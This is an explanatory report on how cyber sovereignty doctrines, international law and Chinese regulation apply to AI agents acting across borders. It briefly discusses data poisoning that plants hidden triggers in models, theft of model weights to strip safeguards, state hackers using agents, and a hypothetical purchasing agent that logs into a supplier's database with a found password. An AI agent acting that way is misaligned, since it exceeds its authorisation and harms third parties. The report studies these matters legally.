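# National Cyber Sovereignty Doctrines and the Control of Cross-Border AI Agents

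## What is cyber sovereignty, and how does an AI agent cross borders?

Cyber sovereignty is a state's claim to supreme authority over the networks, data and online activity within its territory. China, Russia, the European Union and the United States all claim this authority, on different grounds and with different legal tools. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with software tools, under limited human direction. The agent's user, the company that built its model, the servers it runs on and the websites it acts on may all be in different countries. An ordinary task performed by such a cross-border agent, like buying machine parts, can fall under the claims of all four powers at once.

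### Cyber sovereignty and its neighbours

Pierucci (2025), in *Sovereignty in the Digital Era*, traces the idea of sovereignty to the French jurist Jean Bodin, who in 1576 described it as the highest, absolute and perpetual power over the members of a commonwealth. Scholars usually date its territorial form to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, though historians have often challenged this account. Pierucci adopts the modern definition "supreme legitimate authority within a territory" and distinguishes sovereignty in law from sovereignty in fact. The difference is large online, where a government may have an undisputed right to regulate a service but no practical way to do so.

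The phrase "cyber sovereignty" came out of Chinese debates around 2000. According to Pierucci, Chinese scholars saw the decentralised internet, and American dominance of the bodies that run it, as a vehicle for American power. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024), published by Wuhan University with ten other Chinese institutions, defines the term much as the Chinese government does, as a state's "internal supremacy and external independence" over the infrastructure, entities, behaviour and data in its territory. The paper divides the subject into four layers: physical equipment, technical standards, software and content, and users and platforms.

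Western lawyers describe the internal side of sovereignty in nearly the same words. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, says a state has authority over the infrastructure, persons and cyber activities on its territory. Governments therefore disagree less about the definition than about what the authority is for and how far past the border it extends. Lawyers also dispute whether sovereignty is a binding rule of its own or only a principle behind other rules.

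Some scholars reject cyber sovereignty altogether. Milton Mueller, as summarised by Pierucci, argues that the internet's technical structure defeats territorial authority and that states should treat cyberspace as a global commons. The first claim has not held up well. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that China's filtering system and its restrictions on service providers drove out Google and Yahoo, which is hard to reconcile with an internet beyond state control. Mueller's argument about structure is somewhat stronger when applied to AI agents, as explained below.

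Three other terms often appear in the same debates.

*Digital sovereignty* is mostly a European phrase. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) draws the usual contrast between Russia and China, which favour strict national control, and the United States and EU countries, which favour an open global internet. Within a month of that article's publication, every EU government had signed the *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), which defines digital sovereignty as the ability "to act autonomously and to freely choose their own solutions". The signatories deny that this amounts to isolation or protectionism. Austria, which initiated the text, described the ability as belonging to individuals and businesses too, in an information note circulated as the Council of the EU's *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025). Cyber sovereignty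 is therefore about authority, while digital sovereignty is largely about capacity. For example, Germany can legislate for an American cloud service that operates in Germany but may still be unable to do without it.

*AI sovereignty* applies the concern with capacity to AI. Tanner and colleagues define it as a spectrum of strategies that help a country make its own decisions about AI infrastructure and its use. They consider complete independence infeasible for almost any country because the minerals, energy, chips, networks, data, models and skilled people come from too many places. The term's meaning still varies. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes a "harder" version, in which every component is domestic, from a "softer" one, in which the government keeps some strategic control over its foreign suppliers. Most countries can't afford the harder version,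 and the softer one may give a false sense of security because the suppliers keep their leverage.

A government can pursue any of these aims through *data localization*, a legal duty to collect, store or process certain data inside a country. Some writers also use the term for any rule that burdens the transfer of data abroad. The narrower definition is better here, because a rule that only sets conditions on sending data abroad still lets a company keep it anywhere. *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023), written for the OECD, uses the narrower definition and counts close to 100 measures in 40 countries by early 2023. More than half had been introduced since 2015, and more than two thirds prohibited the data from leaving the country. Cullen International's *Global trends in cloud regulation* (2025)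 found that eight of 14 jurisdictions required local storage of at least some personal data. The 14 did not include Russia, and the two surveys cannot be compared to show a trend because the first counts measures and the second counts jurisdictions.

Governments justify localization by citing privacy, access for regulators, national security, the continuity of critical systems, and help for domestic industry. Del Giovane and colleagues warn that the stated reason is not always the real one.

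### How an agent works

An agent is built around an AI model. On its own, a language model only turns input into output, so it cannot open a web page or pay an invoice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers surround the model with "scaffolding", meaning tools and the code that connects them to it. The tools may include a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, and they let the agent plan, act and keep track of what it has done with much less human oversight than a chatbot needs. One of the report's examples, Manus AI, automates web searches, software development and online purchases.

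The agent works in a loop. The scaffolding sends the model a goal and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a plan and a tool call, which is a request to outside software such as a search service, a database or a payment system. The scaffolding carries out the call and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then revises the plan if necessary and issues another call. The loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it.

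The model can use only what it receives as input, so anything the agent reads, such as a price list or a colleague's phone number, must be sent to the computers running the model. This has large legal consequences because, if those computers are abroad, a company that stores its files in its own country still exports their contents whenever the agent reads them through a tool call.

The company that develops the model is usually not the one that deploys the agent. The model provider supplies the model, often by letting customers send it requests over the internet. The deployer builds or buys the agent and runs it, and a user gives it tasks. These parties and the machines involved can all be in different countries.

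### A purchase in several countries

A hypothetical manufacturer in Germany uses an agent for purchasing. The scaffolding runs on the manufacturer's computers, but the model belongs to an American company and runs in a data center in Ireland. An employee asks the agent to find a new supplier for a pump valve and order 500 below a set price.

1. The scaffolding sends the request to the model in Ireland, along with a catalogue of online tools.
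2. The model asks for a web search. The results include a Chinese supplier whose product pages are in Chinese.
3. The model picks a translation tool from the catalogue. The tool happens to run in Singapore. The scaffolding sends the pages there, receives the translation and passes it on to Ireland.
4. The model asks for the manufacturer's contact list, to find out who handles deliveries of this part. The list includes Russian citizens, and their names and phone numbers now reach Ireland as well.
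5. The model fills in an order form, and the scaffolding submits it to the supplier's website in China.
6. The website returns a confirmation. The model reads it and reports that the job is done.

| Where a border can fall | In the example | Country | What the government there can act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The employee | Germany | The person giving instructions |
| Deployer | The manufacturer | Germany | The firm, its money and its computers |
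| Model provider | The company that built the model | United States | The company and its control of the service |
| Data center | The servers running the model | Ireland | The building, the machines and any data on them |
| Tool | The translation service | Singapore | The service and its records |
| Target system | The supplier's website | China | The website, the supplier and the goods |

Russia has no row in the table because no machine or company in the example is Russian. Its only connection to the example is that some people on a list are Russian nationals. Germany and Ireland are both EU members, so one body of European law covers the user, the deployer and the data center.

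Even a single row can have more than one answer. Stanford HAI notes that national control of computing can refer to a data center's location, its owner's nationality or its chip supplier's nationality. The computing in the example is Irish by location but may well be American by ownership.

### Making rules, judging and enforcing

In international law, jurisdiction means the legal reach of a state's authority. International lawyers divide it by what the state is doing, and Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* describes three kinds.

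Prescriptive jurisdiction, the power to make rules, is the broadest of the three and regularly extends abroad. The standard ground is territory, which covers acts that begin in a country as well as acts completed there. A state may also regulate its own nationals abroad, conduct abroad that injures its nationals, foreign threats to its security, and a few crimes, such as genocide, that concern all states. These grounds allow Germany to regulate the manufacturer, the United States to regulate its own company's conduct in Ireland, and China to regulate an order that arrives on a Chinese website. Russia's position is weaker because it would need to argue that the handling of its citizens' data abroad injures them, or find some other link.

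These claims can all be valid at once. Ryngaert finds no formal ranking among the grounds. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by European and Chinese legal experts, finds no customary rule for deciding between overlapping claims.

Adjudicative jurisdiction is the power of courts to hear a case. Van Benthem and colleagues include it in the other two kinds, but Ryngaert shows why it should be named separately in private disputes, because a court can hear a case and decide it under another country's law. If the valves are faulty, a German court might take the case and apply Chinese contract law. States seldom protest when a foreign court does this, but they may refuse to recognise the judgment afterwards. The manufacturer could then collect only if the supplier owns something in Germany.

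Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to carry out the law by coercive acts, such as arresting a suspect, seizing evidence or inspecting a building. A state may normally use this power only in its own territory. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the classic authority, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a rule of international law permits it. The usual exception is when the other state consents, either case by case or in a treaty.

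A state's power to enforce rules is much narrower than its power to make them because two police forces cannot both have the final say over the same server room. When two legislatures regulate the same purchase, the result may be no worse than extra paperwork. But a state that sends officers into another country directly displaces the local government's authority, however reasonable the law they are enforcing. So German inspectors can examine the manufacturer's computers, but they cannot enter the Irish data center without Irish consent, and they have no power to take down the Chinese website.

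Governments can act across borders indirectly by giving orders to a company at home that controls something abroad. An American authority that wants data from a server in Ireland may not need to send anyone there if the company holding the data is in the United States. Van Benthem and colleagues observe that governments collect data across borders this way more often than by direct access. Ryngaert regards the legality of such orders as unsettled, since Western states increasingly issue them or plan to, but the practice is far from universal. This route is especially promising for controlling AI agents because they depend heavily on a model provider, which can be in one country while its model runs in another.

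### Why agents are harder to place than websites

The problem of locating computation predates AI agents. Van Benthem and colleagues point out that a cloud provider can split one processing job among servers in several countries, which leaves regulators with little idea where it took place. But the provider chose those servers, and a customer can often require a particular region by contract. A website is easier still to locate, since its owner picks a host and visitors come to it.

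An agent chooses destinations while it is running. In the example, the model picked a translation tool in Singapore from a catalogue, and nobody at the manufacturer decided to send anything there. If that tool had been offline, the model might have picked one in India or Brazil. The choice can also depend on what the agent has just read, so the same request may take a different route on another day. This is a problem for any law that relies on a company knowing in advance where its data will go. Mueller's doubts about territory look stronger here than they did for websites, although every server on the route is still in some country.

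Agents act as well as transmit data. The translation only moved text, whereas the order may create a contract, commit money and set goods in motion in China. This difference affects which states can claim jurisdiction. According to van Benthem and colleagues, attention has shifted to where an act has its results because data processing is hard to locate, and the EU has partly based its data protection law on this approach, as China arguably has too. Results are easier to find and prove than the location of processing. An agent that buys, books, pays or deletes things can produce a result in every country where it does so, giving each government a credible ground for applying its law.

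The deployer may not foresee that those laws will apply. Ryngaert questions whether a fleeting contact, such as an email passing through a server in the United States, should be enough to bring someone under a country's law, because the sender could hardly have foreseen it. An American court has nevertheless accepted that link in a foreign bribery case. Unlike the sender of an email, who at least chose the recipient, the German manufacturer chose neither the supplier nor the translation tool. It would learn of Singapore's part in the purchase only by reading the agent's logs, if at all.

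## What does international law say about an agent acting inside another country?

The valve order involved only websites and tools open to any customer. Other agents enter networks without permission, and some of them work for governments. No treaty settles when one state's entry into another's networks is unlawful, so governments argue from customary international law, which forms when states follow a practice and regard it as legally binding. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris* and look for it mainly in what governments say about the law. More than 100 states have published their views, alone or through a regional body, according to the *EU Statement UN Global Mechanism*, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) released in July 2026. These states agree that a cyber operation as destructive as an armed attack violates sovereignty. CCDCOE finds no agreed threshold for less destructive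 operations.

### Three views of unauthorised access

*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) attributes the disagreement to a trade-off. A strict rule protects a state's networks from foreign intrusion but also limits what the state's own hackers may do abroad. Governments fall into three camps depending on which they value more.

France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a foreign state breaches international law. The French defence ministry took this position in a paper that CCDCOE reprints as *National position of France* (2019). The paper refers to "cyberattacks", but Opinio Juris' *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019) explains that the word covers any operation that compromises a system's confidentiality, so access alone is enough. The African Union, which has 55 member states, expressly rejects any minimum level of harm in the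 *Common position of the African Union* (2024), also reprinted by CCDCOE. It argues that tolerating minor intrusions would in practice privilege the most powerful states. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) points out that this position makes online spying unlawful too, contrary to the traditional view that espionage does not in itself violate international law. An article in Lawfare finds French practice at odds with France's stated position.

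The middle camp judges a breach of sovereignty by its effects. Its main text is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of the law written by experts under CCDCOE's auspices. The manual treats sovereignty as a binding rule, but a breach requires physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions, such as holding elections. Most Western states take roughly this view, and Costa Rica listed the same three effects in July 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). *Violations of Territorial Sovereignty in Cyberspace* objects that most of the manual's experts would let a state plant malicious code in a foreign system without breaching sovereignty. Sovereignty has traditionally included the right to decide who enters, whether or not they cause damage.

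Britain and the United States interpret international law in ways that leave them the most freedom to operate. In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, rejected the idea of a separate sovereignty rule for cyberspace, saying "there is no such rule", as Just Security reported. Britain relies on the ban on intervention, which applies only when one state coerces another over matters the other is entitled to decide freely. In the 2022 speech *International Law in Future Frontiers*, Braverman, then attorney general, interpreted coercion broadly enough to cover attacks that stop hospital computers or cut power to homes.

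The United States has not committed itself either way. In its official statement, which CCDCOE reprints as *National position of the United States of America* (2021), it accepts that a remote operation could violate international law "in certain circumstances" but denies that it does so automatically. One reason it gives is that the internet's design makes some encroachment on other countries inevitable. This argument is fair for ordinary traffic but weaker for break-ins, because no network design requires them.

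Suppose an intelligence service sends an agent into a foreign company's network, where the agent copies design files and leaves everything working. In a second case, the service's agent disables a foreign hospital's computers.

| Position | Agent copies files | Agent disables a hospital's computers |
|---|---|---|
| France and the African Union | Breach of sovereignty on entry | Breach of sovereignty on entry |
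| *Tallinn Manual 2.0* and most Western states | Probably no breach | Breach, because the computers stop working |
| United Kingdom | No breach, because nobody is coerced | Prohibited intervention, if coercive |
| United States | Not unlawful in itself | Possibly a prohibited intervention |

The first column matters more for agents because they can read and copy data more easily than they can do anything else. An agent that picks its own route may also enter a server in a third country that no official selected. Under the strict rule, that entry is another breach, against a state with which the government had no dispute, though under the effects-based view it is probably not a breach.

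### When a company's agent breaks in

If the German manufacturer's agent, looking for a lower price, finds a password in an online file and uses it to log in to the Chinese supplier's internal database, the company may have committed a crime under Chinese law. But Germany has probably not violated Chinese sovereignty, even on the strictest view. The African Union explicitly says that only an act attributable to a state can violate sovereignty, though CCDCOE records some disagreement about whether private parties can do so on their own.

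*Attribution* is the legal step of treating a person's or company's act as a state's. France, Britain and the United States describe it similarly. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as its army, for private bodies to which it gives governmental powers, and for anyone acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. The United States also includes acts that a government later adopts as its own. If German officials had told the manufacturer to search the supplier's database, the break-in would be attributed to Germany. A state is not responsible for what the agent does merely because the model provider or the data center is on its territory.

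*When AI runs the operations*, by Kraprayoon and Ee, cites a November 2025 assessment by the American AI company Anthropic that a Chinese state-sponsored group had turned to AI agents for hacking. Calling the group "state-sponsored" does not settle whether its acts are legally attributable to China. In the 1986 *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice held that funding and equipping an armed group did not by itself make the group's acts those of the United States.

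Agents complicate attribution because they can take steps that nobody specifically instructed. A government might hire a contractor to map a foreign network, and the contractor's agent might disable a machine along the way. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on identifiable human intent, which automated systems remove. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that the law is moving towards effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability, which would make intent less important. The published French and American tests fit this second view better because they depend on who acted and who gave the instructions, and do not require proof that an official wanted the particular result. A government that runs an agent itself would therefore find it hard to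 avoid responsibility by blaming the software. The contractor's case is harder to resolve because the government may not have instructed or controlled the act that caused the damage.

States also disagree about what evidence an accuser must have or disclose. The United States holds that a victim state may judge the facts for itself, as long as it acts reasonably, and does not have to be certain or publish its evidence. France also says there is no duty to publish evidence, while Russia wants accusers to be required to provide it. Tracing an agent to a rented server shows where it ran but may reveal very little about who gave it the task.

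When an operation cannot be attributed to a state, the victim can invoke *due diligence*, a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states. The International Court of Justice stated the principle in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. In the African Union's version, a state must take feasible measures once it knows, or should know, of a wrongful operation that starts in or passes through its territory. A state that takes such measures meets the duty even if they fail, and nobody may presume that a state knew of an operation just because the servers are on its territory. France accepts the duty as customary law and applies it to attacks by private actors too.

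The United States says it has not found the practice and *opinio juris* to support a general duty. It still says that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory must take reasonable steps, and South Africa told the United Nations the same in July 2026. Just Security suggests that states arguably must take care when they allow people to develop and deploy agents on their territory, which would require supervision before anyone complains. A duty that begins with notice may begin too late, since an agent can finish its work before one government has written to another.

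The duty may also fall on several states at once. If an agent's scaffolding runs in Germany and its model in Ireland, the harmful commands pass through both countries. Either government might be able to stop the agent, and each might reasonably expect the other to do it.

### Disabling an agent on a foreign server

Suppose an agent on a rented server abroad is shutting down hospital systems, and its deployer has no link to the government there. The victim state's cyber unit is able to enter the server and delete the agent.

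The African Union considers it unlawful for a state to delete an agent on a foreign server without permission. Its common position rules out enforcement on foreign territory in response to cyber activity coming from there, even when the enforcement causes no harm. *In Defense of Sovereignty in the Wake of Tallinn 2.0* relies on the *Lotus* judgment to show that sovereignty is a binding rule, and the judgment's ban on exercising power abroad also suggests that the deletion would be unlawful. The answer is less clear under the effects-based view, because deleting the agent stops a program from working but may leave the server unharmed. Japan, which holds this view, has authorised its own "remote access and neutralization measures", and Kurosaki says Japan is relying on the latitude the view allows. Britain might need no special justification, since removing a criminal's software hardly coerces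 the government of the country where it runs.

A state that does need a justification has three main options.

*Consent* is the safest legal basis. If the government of the country hosting the server agrees, the access is no longer unauthorised and all the camps can accept it. But getting consent takes time, and a government that benefits from the attack will probably refuse.

*Countermeasures* are acts that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take in response to another state's breach. According to the American statement, they must target only the responsible state, be necessary and proportionate, aim to bring that state back into compliance, and end once the breach ends. The victim must normally demand that the breach stop before acting, except in an emergency. When the agent is private, the only likely breach by a state is a failure of due diligence, and a government that knew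 nothing about the agent has not breached that duty. France accepts that a real failure can justify countermeasures. The United States would struggle to make the same argument because it doubts that a general duty of due diligence exists. The African Union has reserved its position on whether countermeasures are lawful in cyberspace.

States also disagree about who may take countermeasures. France allows only the victim state to take them, while Braverman left open whether other states could do so on its behalf. The disagreement matters most to small countries. Kiribati, a Pacific state of 120,000 people, told the United Nations that it could not prevent or respond to a cyberattack by another state, so it would gain little from a right to countermeasures that it had to exercise alone.

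*Necessity* requires no wrongdoing by anyone, which makes it the best fit for a private agent. But the victim must face a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, have no other way to avert it, and not seriously harm an essential interest of the other country. France says it may invoke necessity against a cyberattack on roughly these terms. The hospital case could qualify if a call to the hosting company would not have stopped the agent in time. A case where an agent is only copying files almost certainly would not. Kurosaki calls the plea narrow and contested, and the African Union has reserved its position on necessity too.

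### Would AI give Washington and London reasons to want the stricter rule?

Kurosaki argues that the American and British positions now leave both countries' most valuable technology without legal protection. That technology is training data and model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. A foreign agency that copies the weights neither damages the developer's model, which keeps working, nor coerces the government. The theft therefore falls outside both the effects-based rule and the British ban on intervention, even though the thief can remove the model's safeguards and nobody can retrieve the copy.

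Data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data so that a model learns hidden behaviour, is equally hard to classify. Kurosaki cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets used to train major models for as little as $60. A poisoned model may behave normally until a trigger appears months or years later. A lawyer could argue that the model was impaired from the start but would have trouble proving it. Under the French rule, the victim would need to prove only the unauthorised access and who was behind it.

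If the intrusion does not break international law, the victim state cannot take countermeasures. It can still resort to retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as sanctions and expelling diplomats. Britain and the United States both treat AI as a security asset. Britain calls its AI computing infrastructure a "critical strategic asset". The United States placed export controls on advanced model weights but rescinded them in May 2025. In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of AI systems. Kurosaki reads such measures as implicit claims that stealing or corrupting these assets is wrongful, and expects them to help push customary law towards the strict rule.

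One objection is that domestic policy is not evidence of customary law. An export control limits what companies may send abroad, but it does not address whether a foreign state that steals the same thing has broken international law. Similarly, states criminalize spying against themselves while continuing to spy on each other, and those criminal laws have not settled whether peacetime espionage violates international law.

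Kurosaki concedes that legislation is not *opinio juris* and relies instead on the reasons governments give for their laws. China and Russia do justify their data laws by sovereign control over territory. Kurosaki puts the EU's limits on data transfers in the same group, but this is less convincing because those limits rest mainly on individuals' right to data protection.

The two governments' statements on international law also give the argument little support so far. On 22 July 2026, six days before Kurosaki's article appeared, the United States told the United Nations that existing law was "fit for purpose" and that it would oppose any language calling it insufficient. Britain said at the same meeting that states have a right to use cyber capabilities within the limits of international law. Neither endorsed a rule against unauthorised access. The strict camp's numbers are also less decisive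 than they look, because 55 of its states share a single document and custom does not form by majority vote. However, Brazil helped the camp's case by saying that a state's failure to protest against an act does not mean it accepts the act as lawful. By that reasoning, decades of silence about spying are weaker evidence of its legality than defenders of espionage suppose.

Kurosaki is more persuasive about American interests than about law. The United States has more to lose from intrusion than it did when its main secrets were files about its capabilities, because stolen model weights are a capability in themselves. But agents also give it more to lose from the strict rule. Kraprayoon and Ee report that in its March 2026 cyber strategy, the United States promises to use agentic AI for "network defense and disruption", and a ban on all unauthorised access would prohibit much of that disruption.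 In return, Washington would gain the right to take countermeasures and a common legal basis for acting with its allies. Kurosaki criticises sanctions and indictments for coming only after the theft, but countermeasures would also come after it.

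## What does China claim, and how does it govern agents?

Chinese scholars began debating cyber sovereignty around 2000, and the government adopted it as official policy in 2010. China has since based three data laws on it and issued a policy on AI agents. In 2026 it forced an American company to give up an agent developer that had left China the year before.

### From white paper to statute

In June 2010 the State Council, China's cabinet, declared in a white paper, *The Internet in China*, that "within Chinese territory the Internet is under the jurisdiction of Chinese sovereignty" and that foreigners in the country must obey its internet laws. This territorial claim was unremarkable, since most governments police what people do online within their borders. But the paper's list of forbidden content was broader than a democracy's would be, and included anything that subverts state power.

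Xi Jinping widened the claim in a December 2015 speech at the World Internet Conference, which China hosts in Wuzhen. The white paper had been about policing the internet at home, but Xi's proposal covered the whole internet. He based cyber sovereignty on the United Nations Charter's principle that states are equal, and concluded that every country may choose how to develop and regulate the internet. He also said that governments should help run the global network on an equal footing and that none should seek "cyber hegemony". His proposal would give governments the leading role, whereas Washington wants them to share it with companies, engineers and civil society.

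Three statutes turned the doctrine into legal duties. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, regulates networks, and its first article lists protecting cyberspace sovereignty among its aims. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers data of every kind. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers information about people.

The two later laws also apply to some people and conduct outside China. The Data Security Law covers data handling abroad that harms China's national security, its public interest or the rights of its citizens and organisations. The Personal Information Protection Law covers foreign companies that sell to people in China or analyse their behaviour. The German manufacturer whose agent ordered valves is probably outside both laws, because it was buying from China rather than selling to people there, and an ordinary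 order harms nobody. A German shop whose agent recommends products to customers in Shanghai would have to comply with the Personal Information Protection Law.

### Which data must stay, and how the rest may leave

China does not require all data to stay in the country. The general duty to store data there falls on three kinds of organisation:

- Operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning networks in fields such as energy, transport and finance whose failure would seriously harm the country. They must keep personal information and "important data" in China. Important data is data that could endanger national security, the economy or public health if it leaked.
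- State bodies, for the personal information they handle.
- Companies that handle information about more people than a limit set by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator.

Some industries face additional rules. Ride-hailing platforms, for example, must keep their users' data in China, and carmakers must keep important data there, including traffic data from around military sites.

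Even these organisations may send copies abroad if they pass a security assessment. Other companies may store data anywhere, but they normally need to complete one of three procedures to send personal information out of China. In a *security assessment*, the CAC examines the purpose of the transfer and the risks at the destination before approving it. Under a *standard contract*, the sender and the foreign recipient sign a contract written by the CAC and file it with the regulator. Under *certification*, an approved body vouches for the sender's handling of data. Important data can leave China only after a security assessment.

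Chinese regulators count remote access from abroad as a data export. If someone in Dublin can open a file on a server in Shanghai, the owner of the file has exported it. An agent in Shanghai that sends the same file to a model in Dublin also exports it.

In March 2024, after foreign businesses complained about the cost of these procedures, the CAC exempted many transfers. It also set new thresholds based on the number of people whose data a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

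| What the company sends abroad | Procedure, unless an exemption applies |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people | None |
| Ordinary personal information about 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive information, such as medical records, about fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Information about more people than this | Security assessment |
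| Any important data | Security assessment |
| Any personal information held by a critical infrastructure operator | Security assessment |

A company can transfer some personal information abroad without any procedure, whatever the volume. This includes information it needs to perform a contract with the person concerned, such as a purchase, payment or hotel booking, to manage staff across borders, or to respond to an emergency. Data from trade, transport, research or manufacturing is also exempt if it contains no personal information or important data. The CAC lets companies assume that their data is not "important" unless the authorities have told them otherwise, directly or in a published notice. Free trade zones may draw up their own lists of data that needs a procedure, and all other data is then exempt.

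The contract exemption suits agents that book and buy things. An agent in Beijing can send a traveller's passport details to a hotel in Rome, because the hotel needs them. If the agent sent the traveller's whole calendar to a model abroad to find a free weekend, the exemption would not cover the transfer, and the deployer would have to rely on the volume threshold. China was still revising the system in mid-2026, when Li's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* listed cross-border transfers and simpler compliance for small handlers of personal information among the subjects of new rules.

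The 2024 changes did not touch the Data Security Law's separate ban on handing data to foreign courts or police without approval.

### The May 2026 policy on agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which translates the text in full, this was the first time China had systematically treated agents as a separate subject. Much of the document promotes agents. It proposes 19 uses, from factory scheduling to court paperwork, and supports a government target of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027.

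The part of the Opinions that matters most for users divides decisions into three classes: those only the user may take, those the agent may take with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may take by itself. Users must keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. But the Opinions do not assign any particular decision to a class. In the valve example, the employee authorised an order of 500 below a set price. That might be enough, or the employee might also have to confirm the supplier and the final sum. It is also unclear how a user can have the final say over a payment the agent has already made. Developers could make the agent ask before every irreversible step, but this would make it much less useful.

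Supervision depends on where companies use the agent. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the relevant regulator will decide which uses to permit and supervise them through filing (notifying the regulator of a product), testing and recalls. The Opinions do not list these sectors, but they call for mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. For entertainment and office work, they rely on companies' own assessments, reports to regulators, platform rules and industry self-regulation, so a purchasing agent like the German one would probably face light supervision. Recalling an agent would presumably mean that the provider disables or replaces the faulty version, which is much harder when customers have downloaded it than when it runs on the provider's servers.

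The Opinions also propose an "intelligent internet" in which agents deal directly with each other. The three agencies want to explore platforms where developers would register agents, declare what the agents can do and manage their digital identities. An agent identity is a verifiable identifier that links an agent to whoever is responsible for it. The register would show an agent's developer, deployment method, interface protocols and compliance certificates, which could help investigators trace an agent after an incident. The Opinions set no deadline for the platforms and do not make registration compulsory.

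Geopolitechs sees a strong emphasis on "indigenous controllability" in the Opinions, but the phrase is the commentator's and the text is milder. The Opinions encourage Chinese open-source communities to make agents work with open-source chips, operating systems and models, and do not forbid foreign ones. They promote a Chinese-backed protocol for connecting agents, the Agent Interconnection Protocol, and direct companies to take an active part in writing international standards. Such standards could matter more abroad than any Chinese statute, because a foreign developer who adopts a protocol also adopts its method of identifying agents. Huawei and Lenovo have also joined an agent standards association run by the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit. The Opinions recommend that companies selling agents overseas comply with local law and culture, which is consistent with Xi's principle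 that each country sets its own rules.

### What is binding?

The official text of the Opinions contains no effective date and no penalties, though some summaries present it as a law with a start date. Captain Compliance's *China Tightens the Reins on AI*, for example, says the Opinions take effect on 15 July 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), published on the government's website, calls them "guidelines". Wang Xinrui, a lawyer cited in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, describes them as a supporting document for the government's wider programme of AI adoption. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only statutes, regulations and formal rules can create penalties, so nobody can be fined for breaching the Opinions alone.

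The July date probably comes from a different measure. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reported that rules on AI with human-like personalities would take effect on 15 July. Those rules are binding, but *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) explains that they cover only services offering continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual partners, and exclude customer service.

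The Opinions will still influence behaviour. Wang says they are aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms, which need rules for trials and purchases. Regulators can also use their existing powers under other laws to require the filing and testing that the Opinions describe.

The strictest existing rules for many agents are the 2023 measures on generative AI. They apply to services, including foreign ones, that generate content for the public in China, and the CAC can have foreign services blocked if they do not comply. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* reports that a new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supervising AI safety but creates no detailed duties for companies. The national legislature has planned work on AI legislation, but no official draft of a general AI law has appeared. A technical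 committee has published security guidelines for deploying agents, which Morrison Foerster classes as practical guidance.

| Instrument | Status | Bearing on agents |
|---|---|---|
| The three data laws | Binding | Control what an agent in China may send abroad |
| Generative AI measures | Binding since August 2023 | Cover agents that generate content for the public in China |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Binding since January 2026 | Basis for later AI rules |
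| Emotional interaction measures | Binding since 15 July 2026 | Cover companions, but few working agents |
| Implementation Opinions on agents | Policy guidance since 8 May 2026 | Classes of decision, supervision by sector, registration |
| Security guidelines for deploying agents | Practical guidance | Advice for deployers |
| General AI law | No official draft | None yet |

### Manus: the company that tried to leave

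Eleven days before the Opinions appeared, Beijing had shown that it could control an agent company without any law on agents.

Manus, whose agent automates tasks such as online purchases, began in China. Xiao Hong founded the company in 2022, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Manus released the agent in March 2025 to great excitement, and the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round the next month. That summer Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期* (宋, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the company laid off most of its roughly 120 employees in China. Other Chinese technology companies have made similar moves to avoid conflicting demands from Beijing and Washington.

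The American company Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for about $2 billion. Ten days later China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. On 27 April 2026 the NDRC prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

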